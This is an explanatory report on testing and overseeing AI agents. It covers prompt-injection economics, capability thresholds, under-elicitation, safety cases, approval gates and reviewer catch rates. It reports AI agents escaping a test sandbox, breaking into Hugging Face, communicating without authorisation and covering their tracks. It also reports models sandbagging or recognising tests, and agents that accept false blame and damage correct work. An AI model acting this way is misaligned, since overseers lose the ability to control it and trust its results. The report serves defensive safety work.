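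Having only two of the three properties doesn't make an agent safe, although a diagram of the rule labels those combinations safe. An attacker could still make the second version promise customers a refund they aren't owed, or make the third leave an urgent complaint out of its summary. The rule also doesn't stop a customer from lying on the refund form. Meta makes the narrower claim that the rule avoids the most serious consequences of prompt injection.

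The payment system still needs to check each refund itself. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorised to take.

Limiting attempts also helps. With a 0.5% success rate per attempt, a limit of ten attempts gives an attacker about a 5% chance of succeeding. But someone with 20 accounts gets 200 attempts and a 63% chance, so the company should tie the limit to something hard to duplicate, such as a verified payment card. The company also can't count attempts made elsewhere. GPT-Red practised in a simulation before it attacked the vending machine, and a fraudster could practise on the same commercial model that the assistant uses.

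### When imperfect robustness is good enough

A company doesn't need to stop every attack if attackers gain little and each attempt costs them money. Suppose each attempt on the live system costs a fraudster $2 because it needs a real order and a payment card. At a 0.5% success rate, finding a working message takes 200 attempts on average, which cost $400 and produce one $50 refund. If the message then works half the time, each further attempt nets $23 on average, so the fraudster needs about 15 more to break even. If the company notices the pattern and blocks it after five wrong refunds in total, the fraudster loses about $166.

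If the fraudster can practise for free elsewhere, the same five refunds bring a profit of about $230. The company loses $250 either way, so it can accept the risk as long as it can spot the wrong refunds and its daily budget limits the damage from any it misses. Since the assistant's replies may look normal, staff should compare refunds with an independent record, such as returned parcels.

Contests may also exaggerate how hard real attackers will try. Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) describes one with $300,000 in prizes, far more than a $50 refund. Attacks on the open web still seem fairly crude. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google and the security company Forcepoint found injections aimed at theft and fraud but no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Google saw malicious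 examples rise 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google searched only public web pages, so its results don't show how many attacks arrive by email.

Some attackers are also less likely to try if they can be traced. A customer who asks for a refund has usually given the company a name, an address and a payment card, while someone who sends an email can use a throwaway account. For refunds in a logged-in chat, the team can reasonably rely on evals, a cap and attempt limits, provided the assistant sees only that customer's records and no text from other people. This applies even though the chat has all three of Meta's properties.

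The same reasoning doesn't apply to personal data or account deletions. Someone looking for a former partner's address needs to succeed only once, and may not care what the search costs or whether anyone traces it later. If the assistant has all three properties and could reveal that address, a person should approve the message before it is sent, even if every attack in the last test failed.

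## Judge evaluations of catastrophic risk in frontier models

Nobody can check every use of a model that millions of people share, so the laboratories that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have to decide in advance whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computer systems. Both of the circumstances in which evals are not enough can apply here, because some people will try to cause the harm and nobody can reverse it.

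The company behind the support assistant rents its model from a provider, so the provider makes these decisions. The company's tests of refunds and deletions are irrelevant to them.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a laboratory has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe how laboratories usually test for one:

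1. They list the ways in which the model could cause serious harm.
2. They design proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for the dangerous ones.
3. They try to get the model to complete the proxy tasks.
4. If it can, they take a step such as withholding the model or halting its training until they have dealt with the risk.

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each risk it tracks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to open up new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. One criterion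 for including a risk is that the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable, so a rollback couldn't repair it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, found a similar pattern in the three company policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It reports that all three set conditions for halting development and include tests meant to bring out a model's full capabilities.

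### Showing that a capability is absent

When a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, either it lacks the ability or the evaluators haven't found out how to use it. The failure proves that the model is safe only if two implications hold:

dangerous ability ⇒ ability to do the proxy task ⇒ success in the test

The first fails if the model could cause the harm without the proxy ability. The second fails if the evaluators don't get the model's best performance, a problem known as under-elicitation.

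*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of an evaluation that badly underestimated a model. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one common type of software vulnerability. A Google project, Naptime, then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. The model then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

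Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute conclude that evals can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. The rule of three doesn't solve this problem, because it limits the failure rate only for the method tested, not for a better method invented later. A model may also learn a missing step from instructions it receives during a task, so narrowly failing every part of a dangerous task is weak evidence that it couldn't complete the whole.

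Forecasting the risks of future models also requires assuming that precursors, the easier abilities laboratories look for, will appear before the dangerous ones and leave time to act. But precursors and dangerous abilities might appear together, or both might appear between two rounds of testing. Barnett and Thiergart therefore argue that evaluations should not be the main assurance that a model is safe, or the only trigger for precautions.

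The strength of their argument depends on who might cause the harm. The table applies their assumptions to three cases. The column on published weights extends their point that attackers who have a model's weights are in much the same position as its evaluators.

| What must be true | People misuse a model that the laboratory hosts | People misuse published weights | The model itself acts against its developers' intentions |
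|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every route to harm | Possible with expert help, but hard to show for well-funded states | Must also hold for routes that people discover later | Very hard to show, because the model may notice routes that people don't |
| A model that fails the proxy task would fail at the real one | Possible if evaluators understand the attack as well as attackers do | Must also hold for later tools and methods | Doubtful, because the model may work in ways that people wouldn't |
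| Evaluators got the model's best performance | Possible if they can retrain the model and the public can't | Doubtful, because attackers can retrain it too | No known way to show it |

### Whether strong elicitation and a safety margin are enough

A laboratory can reply that it doesn't need proof. A model's failure to do a dangerous task in testing may be enough evidence if the laboratory's evaluators are better than likely attackers at bringing out the model's abilities, and if the laboratory acts well before those abilities become dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart partly agree, because evaluators can work with versions that have had no safety training and can train them further to do harmful tasks, while the public gets only a monitored service. With this access, evaluators could in principle determine whether people can misuse the model, but Barnett and Thiergart thought the evaluations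 of 2024 fell well short of that.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much elicitation matters. Let *q* be the chance, before testing, that a model has a dangerous ability, and *s* the chance that the evaluators would find it if it were there. If they find nothing, the remaining chance is

*q*(1 − *s*) / [*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)]

If *q* is 20% and *s* is 70%, a clean result lowers the chance to 7%. If *s* is 95%, it falls to 1.2%. Better elicitation therefore makes a clean result much stronger evidence of low risk, but the laboratory has to know *s*. It can estimate *s* by training a model to hide a known ability and checking whether the evaluators recover it. This test reveals little about abilities that no person has, because nobody can write training examples for them.

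A safety margin helps with errors in *s*, but its size is hard to choose. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi's commentary on the first version of the policy, argues that no team can elicit every capability that internet users will find after release, so thresholds should allow for this. Suppose a laboratory considers a model dangerous once it can exploit half of the vulnerabilities in a test set. If better scaffolding could multiply the score by 14, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo, the laboratory would have to act at a measured score of 3.5%. A threshold that low would probably catch many harmless models, and the gain could still be larger than 14-fold.

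The reply works best when the model is hosted and the attackers have modest resources. In that case, strong elicitation and a wide margin can reasonably support a release, especially if the laboratory can restrict access when somebody discovers a better method. The reply is much weaker when the attackers are states, whose abilities are secret, or when the model might conceal what it can do.

### Tests that models recognise, and tests they outgrow

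A good score means less if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers have seen models write in their reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities (sandbagging). It could also behave well in a test of its conduct and badly in real use. In the calculation above, if the model hid its ability in half of the tests that would otherwise reveal it, *s* would fall from 70% to 35% and the chance of danger after a clean result would double to 14%.

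The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports OpenAI's proposal that developers track whether their models recognise tests and set levels of recognition that would block further progress. Counting remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning would miss a model that recognised a test without writing that it had. OpenAI also proposed hiding the reasoning from the automated graders used in training, because a model that loses marks for suspicious reasoning might learn to leave it out.

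A test can also become too easy. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was already at least 16 hours. Such a result shows that the model has passed a certain level but not by how much, so a laboratory can't use it to show that a stronger model remains below a higher threshold.

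### What laboratories do when tests cannot exclude a danger

Some laboratories have treated an uncertain result as if the model had reached the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards to prevent it from helping with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not determined that its policy required these safeguards for the model, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models.

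OpenAI did something similar with the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model did well enough on preliminary tests in August that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, even though it had not yet classified the model as Critical.

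On 18 August, OpenAI announced further delays in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

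On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still considered its safeguards good enough for release. Financial Express' *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold* reported that the company planned to make the model public but limit access to its cyber abilities.

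Evals can provide good evidence that a model has an ability, as in the September finding. But the decision to release Astra depended on a different claim, that attackers would not get past the safeguards. OpenAI learned from the capability test how strong its safeguards had to be, but not whether they were strong enough.

*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises OpenAI's rule for resuming work after a Critical finding. The rule allows development to continue once OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but according to the post, OpenAI never published that standard. OpenAI's later posts describe many of its safeguards but don't give outsiders a standard to check them against.

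Evaluations stopped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited it as an example of a model that the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. This is good evidence that test results can lead a company to delay a launch, although OpenAI was under unusual public scrutiny at the time. The case fits Barnett and Thiergart's argument because the tests found bad behaviour, so OpenAI didn't have to rely on a clean result.

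### Weights that nobody can recall

A laboratory that hosts its model can watch for misuse, close accounts and switch off a dangerous function. It loses these options if it publishes the weights, and anyone can then train a copy to ignore safety rules. Before an open-weight release, evaluators should therefore test versions they have retrained to be as dangerous as possible, and leave a wider margin for methods that nobody has invented yet. After the jump from 5% to 71%, OpenAI could have restricted what GPT-4 Turbo did for its users, while the publisher of an open-weight model could only have warned people.

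*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts both publishing weights and offering access through a programming interface as deployment. The two are very different for this decision because a laboratory can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights. Offering a hosted version first can therefore help it find ordinary faults, but even a year without incidents would not show what the model could do once others had retrained a published copy.

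Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believed in 2024 that determined states could already steal the weights of frontier models. If a laboratory's argument depends on attackers having less access than evaluators, it has to include evidence that the weights are secure.

### When the test causes the harm

Withdrawal also fails if the harm happens before release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several AI agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, which host AI models. Astra was not involved. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that agents that summer also communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks.

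This did not require any customer to use the model. The more dangerous the ability under test, the more harm a leak in the test environment can do, so a laboratory needs safeguards before it knows whether the model requires them. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which republishes a New York Times investigation, reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic, like OpenAI, have disclosed models that escaped test environments and attacked other systems.

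Letting a small group of employees use a model first can reveal failures that tests miss, though it doesn't remove the danger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing evals had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evals from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This is a sensible way to find faults if the early ones are not catastrophic.

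After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and replayed the recorded activity through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and over 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it expanded the system.

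In a new incident on 20 September, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. The monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The monitoring worked much better than in July, but the containment failed again. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on a Chinese technology site, adds that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also describes a new control that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order.

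Most of the delay would come before that order. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Up to an hour could pass even if OpenAI met both time limits, whereas the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. Monitoring can interrupt an attack that lasts many hours, like the one on Hugging Face. To prevent faster harm, the laboratory has to rely on isolation, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

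### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* applies them to the developers of frontier models and leaves out companies that build products on those models, such as the one with the support assistant.

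A safety case makes the developer connect each piece of evidence to a claim. For a hosted model with strong cyber abilities, it might argue that:

- evaluators with more access than the public found no ability beyond a stated level;
- red teams spent a stated amount of effort and could not get past the safeguards on the remaining dangerous functions;
- monitoring would detect misuse early enough for staff to stop it;
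- the weights are secure against the attackers that the developer is worried about.

If one claim turns out to be false, a reader can see which others depend on it. For example, if the model recognises tests, that weakens both the evidence about its abilities and any evidence of its good conduct, so the two support each other less than they seem to. *Declare and Justify* proposes requiring developers to publish their assumptions, such as that the model doesn't recognise tests, and to have outside experts review the justifications. Development would halt if the assumptions didn't hold up.

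On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring laboratories to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new and complex ways at each level of capability. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines covered only this stage of training, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

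By November, OpenAI required a safety review of both the model and its safeguards at each stage from research to public release. It has also proposed common rules for the industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary dated 1 December, developers would have to show adequate safeguards at successive thresholds, beginning with how well people can monitor a model. The proposal leaves open the threshold and what would count as passing, the details an auditor needs most.

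### What human sign-off can add

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Other laboratories also keep these decisions in-house. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind policy that gives the review to corporate bodies such as its own safety councils.

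OpenAI's September guidelines would make approval harder to get. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. A colleague from outside the team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in it and gives an independent assessment of the risk, and the training team responds.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head of research or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run.
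4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, the company starts a plan to pause every run that it affects.

Unlike a score, reviewers can question whether a proxy task resembles the real danger, notice that two pieces of evidence rely on the same assumption, and refuse to accept a risk even when the model has passed every test. A named person with a veto is also easier to hold responsible than a committee that only advises.

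Reviewers can't see an ability that the tests failed to reveal. Three leaders who read the same incomplete safety case are likely to miss the same problem, so giving each of them a veto protects much less than three independent investigations would. An automatic pause may be more useful than another required approval, because it takes effect even when nobody responds.

How well sign-off works also depends on whether the people in charge will accept a delay. According to the investigation republished by DT Next, two employees warned OpenAI's executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The employees say the executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible to meet the release dates, and added no safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company takes security reports seriously and has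 internal channels for raising safety concerns, but that it needs to move faster. The executives could have acted on the warning, so requiring their approval again would probably not have prevented the breach.

Outside evaluators have less to lose from a missed release date. OpenAI let two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the breach, and Altman promised in September to expand such access. In October, three dismissed safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the breach, alleged that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had violated its rules on sensitive information. KJZZ's report doesn't settle who is right. An outside review adds little unless the evaluators have enough access to challenge the safety case and employees can speak to them without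 risking their jobs.

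## Put human review before the actions that cannot be undone

Reviewers take time and miss errors, so the team should look for a way to make approval unnecessary before it asks a person to approve every account deletion.

A company can make account deletion reversible by deactivating the account first and erasing the data some weeks later. Meanwhile, it can email the customer a link that restores the account. The email acts as a kind of review by the person who knows best whether they wanted the account deleted. The delay is limited because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally gives the company one month to act on a customer's request for erasure.

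The other way is to not give the assistant the ability to delete accounts. Instead, it explains how to delete an account and links to the settings page, where the customer logs in and confirms. At 100 requests a day, this adds very little work for customers. A confused model or a prompt injection then can't delete anything, as long as the assistant can't reach any credentials that allow deletions. That condition matters because the PocketOS agent found its access token in an unrelated file.

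Some actions allow neither alternative, such as sending personal data, which a support service sometimes has to do. A person should approve those actions before they happen, and should also approve deletions until the company has built one of the alternatives.

### Place the gate at the last step, outside the model

An approval gate holds an action until a person allows it. It works best immediately before the action takes effect, because circumstances can change after an earlier approval. Suppose an employee approves the deletion of a customer's account at ten o'clock, but the request waits in a queue until noon. If the customer writes at eleven that she wants to keep the account, a reviewer at noon could still stop the deletion.

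The assistant may not follow an instruction to ask first, so separate software has to hold the login that can delete accounts and block its use without a valid approval. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, explain why this matters more with agents. When a programmer approves a change to shared code and merges it under their own login, the same person reviews the change and carries it out. If an agent holds the login while the programmer reviews the change elsewhere, the agent can merge it without waiting for approval.

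In their design, only a small program called a commit adapter holds the login. It acts only if a stored record of the approval meets four conditions:

1. The steps that the system actually followed include the required approval. An approval on a different path doesn't count.
2. The reviewer decided under the version of the policy, and the state of the records, that the system fixed when the request began.
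3. The action is exactly the one that the reviewer approved. The record contains a hash, a short code computed from the content, which changes if anyone alters the content.
4. If the system reuses an earlier approval, the two cases match, the earlier reviewer's authority still holds, and the system has written a new record. If it applies an automatic rule instead, the case has passed the rule's checks.

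For example, if Alice approves the deletion of account 4471 and the assistant then submits account 4417, the hashes differ and the adapter blocks the deletion. A log entry that reads "Alice approved" would not have prevented the mistake, because it doesn't identify what she approved.

The evidence for the design is limited to tests of its logic. The software gave the right verdict on all 999 artificial workflow plans, some of which lacked a required approval. The researchers also replayed 271,035 recorded cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, but they didn't compare the design with an approval system in real use. The design assumes that the agent can't reach the login by another route. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a valid record doesn't show that the reviewer made the right decision.

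The replay also shows how a rule for skipping reviews can go wrong. One rule let short, apparently low-risk translations skip review if they passed automatic checks. In about 63% of the reviews this rule removed, the system's decision differed from a person's original decision. A team that wants to exempt "simple" deletions from review should first test its exemption rule on past decisions.

### What a gate does when the agent is wrong

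A gate can stop an agent's action without correcting the mistaken belief behind it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when somebody falsely blames them. In each of 365 tasks, the agent's work is correct, but a later message blames it for a problem. The agent cannot access the facts that would settle the matter, so it should leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

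Among 14 models running as agents in Claude Code, the share of runs that damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7). In one task, an infrastructure manager blames a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate even though it recognised that no replacement existed and that the removal would cut off secure connections.

The researchers then tried three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each running in four different agent programs.

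| Safeguard | Runs in which the agent accepted the false accusation | Runs in which it damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Written rule requiring new evidence before the agent undoes verified work | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| The same gate, active only after warning signs in the conversation | 18.5% | 10.8% |

The gate on irreversible actions reduced damage by about 72%, but it left more false confessions than the written rule did. A support assistant's false confession can be harmful by itself. If a customer wrongly insists that the assistant promised a refund, a gate on payments will block the refund, but the assistant may still apologise and confirm a promise it never made. The team therefore has to test the assistant's messages as well as its actions.

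The gate opened if the agent cited suitable evidence or the user confirmed the action a second time. Because it could open without a person judging the action, this was not a test of human reviewers. The written rule prevented almost as much damage as the gate, although such a rule depends on the model following it.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Reviewers often see too little to make a decision. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't tell users enough about the effect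 on their files, and some reports had both problems. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but anyone who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain-language description of the action, a signal of how easily someone could undo it, and a way to change the details before approving. If nobody responds, the agent should wait. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also suggests that prompts show whether an action is recoverable. For an account deletion, the screen could show:

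- the customer's request in their own words, with the rest of the conversation;
- every account under the customer's email address, with the one that the assistant proposes to delete clearly marked;
- what the customer would lose, such as open orders, store credit and warranty records;
- whether anyone could restore the account, and until when;
- buttons to approve, reject or deactivate the account instead.

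The *Hitchhiker's Guide* would also let the reviewer open a panel with the agent's reasons for the action. This may do harm, because a persuasive reason can make a wrong action look right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI answer and its sources. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the AI's help. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

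The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source was supportive, so some of the difference may come from harder questions. The result still suggests that a support employee should look at the customer's records before reading the assistant's case for deletion. Anthropic takes a similar precaution in its programming agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the automated checker doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The checker performed worse when Anthropic included those explanations and the results of the agent's tools.

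### Whether reviewers catch errors

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, affects trained professionals too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

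Physicians who received unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations were altered in three of the six cases. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of the altered recommendations. If the whole 14.4-point difference in first-choice accuracy came from the three altered cases, accuracy in those cases was almost 29 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians consulted the AI, so the effect on those who did was probably larger still.

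An earlier experiment with mammograms found an even larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The study used a fictitious product rather than a language model, but it shows that expertise gives only partial protection against wrong suggestions.

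Some published rates look more reassuring because they use a different denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so this result doesn't mean that the pathologists caught 93% of the AI's errors. To judge an approval gate, a team needs to know the share of errors that reviewers stop.

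Human review can also make a good system worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations.

The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. If people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. If the AI was more accurate, adding people reduced its performance by 0.54. Two tasks from the same research group illustrate this:

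| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A support employee can be better at deciding on deletions if they can see records that the assistant lacks, or phone the customer. An employee who sees only the assistant's summary probably can't add much.

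Accuracy also treats all errors alike. Wrongly rejecting a deletion request delays a customer by a day, but a customer may lose their account if the reviewer approves a wrong deletion. The company could reasonably want a reviewer who lowered overall accuracy, as long as they stopped more wrong deletions.

### What approval rates conceal

Developers have much more data on how often people approve an agent's actions than on whether those approvals were right. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with an earlier figure of 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes.

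A 97% approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped checking. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against the opposite mistake of treating repeated approvals as evidence that users trust the agent, when they may be tired or under pressure to finish. To find out how well people review, somebody has to give them commands that contain known errors and count how many they catch.

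Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. The dangerous command did not run even if a tester approved it. Testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%). A language model used as an automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The test probably exaggerates how careless people are, because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with its checker. But the command was clearly dangerous, whereas the support assistant's wrong deletions will often look normal.

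Using both the checker and human review would have stopped few more commands than the checker alone. People rejected only six of the 116 commands that the checker let through, about 5%. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the checker alone.

### The errors that remain after review

If the assistant proposes a wrong action in a share *p* of requests, and reviewers catch a share *d* of the errors, the residual failure rate is

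*p*(1 − *d*)

After 3,000 deletion tests without an error, *p* could still be 0.1%, which would mean 36.5 wrong deletions a year. The last column below shows the result with a delay before erasure, assuming for illustration that customers notice and reverse 95% of wrong deletions in time.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Wrong deletions a year | With a delay that saves 95% of accounts |
|---|---|---|
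| No review | 36.5 | 1.8 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 31.5 | 1.6 |
| 71% | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| 87% | 4.7 | 0.2 |

Reviewers would have to catch 97.3% of the errors to limit the company to one wrong deletion a year, which is more than reviewers caught in any of these experiments. Under these assumptions, a delay without review prevents more wrong deletions than a reviewer who catches 87% of the errors. This is the main reason to make the action reversible before building an approval gate. With both the delay and the review, the company gets below one wrong deletion a year.

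Review also reduces the amount of testing the team needs. Without it, the team needs 109,500 error-free tests to show that the assistant makes no more than one wrong deletion a year. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the assistant can make five times as many and still meet that limit, so 21,900 error-free tests are enough.

### Plant known errors to measure the catch rate

The team can measure *d* on its own reviewers:

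1. Write deletion requests in which approval would be a mistake, based on errors that have really happened. In one, the assistant has chosen the wrong one of a customer's two accounts. In another, the customer asked only to pause their emails.
2. Add them to the ordinary queue at random times, and make sure that the software behind the gate will never carry them out.
3. Record which ones each reviewer rejects.
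4. Tell the reviewer afterwards what they caught and missed.
5. Count how many genuine requests they reject, because someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from about 71% to 87%. The team should plan with the lower figure. If the team plants two errors a day, it needs 50 days to plant 100. If reviewers catch 800 of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 77% and 82%, but planting that many would take more than a year.

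The mix of errors matters as much as the number. Suppose half of the 100 errors are obvious and reviewers catch all of them, while the other half involve customers with two accounts and reviewers catch 30. The overall catch rate is 80%, but if nearly all of the assistant's real mistakes involve two accounts, the relevant rate is the 60% for those cases.

### How load and rarity lower the catch rate

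If a careful check takes four minutes, checking 100 deletions takes almost seven hours, a day's work for one person. Checking the 1,000 refund requests too would take another 67 hours a day. If the company doesn't hire more people, each check gets shorter.

Reviewing more actions can prevent less harm if the extra work makes the reviewer miss more errors. Suppose an assistant handles 100 deletions and 1,000 refunds a day and gets 1% of each wrong. If a wrong deletion costs $5,000 and a wrong refund costs $50, each day's errors cost $5,000 for deletions and $500 for refunds. A reviewer who checks only deletions and catches 80% of the errors prevents $4,000 of harm a day. If the same reviewer also has to check refunds and catches only 20% of each kind of error, they prevent $1,100.

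Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The checker's catch rate stayed flat. The testers may have become tired or learned to expect harmless commands. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest.

Learned expectations will probably be a serious problem for reviewers of deletions. If one request in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 99.9% of the time. The company receives a bad request about every ten days, so if five people share the work, each sees one about every 50 days. In the clinical experiments, between 30% and 50% of the altered or simulated recommendations were wrong, which gave participants far more reason to be suspicious. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors than those participants did when errors are rare.

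Planted errors help with this too. Two a day would raise the share of bad requests from 0.1% to about 2%, which gives reviewers a reason to keep looking. It also means the measured catch rate applies only while the team keeps planting errors, so the team should make the planting permanent.

Several other changes may help:
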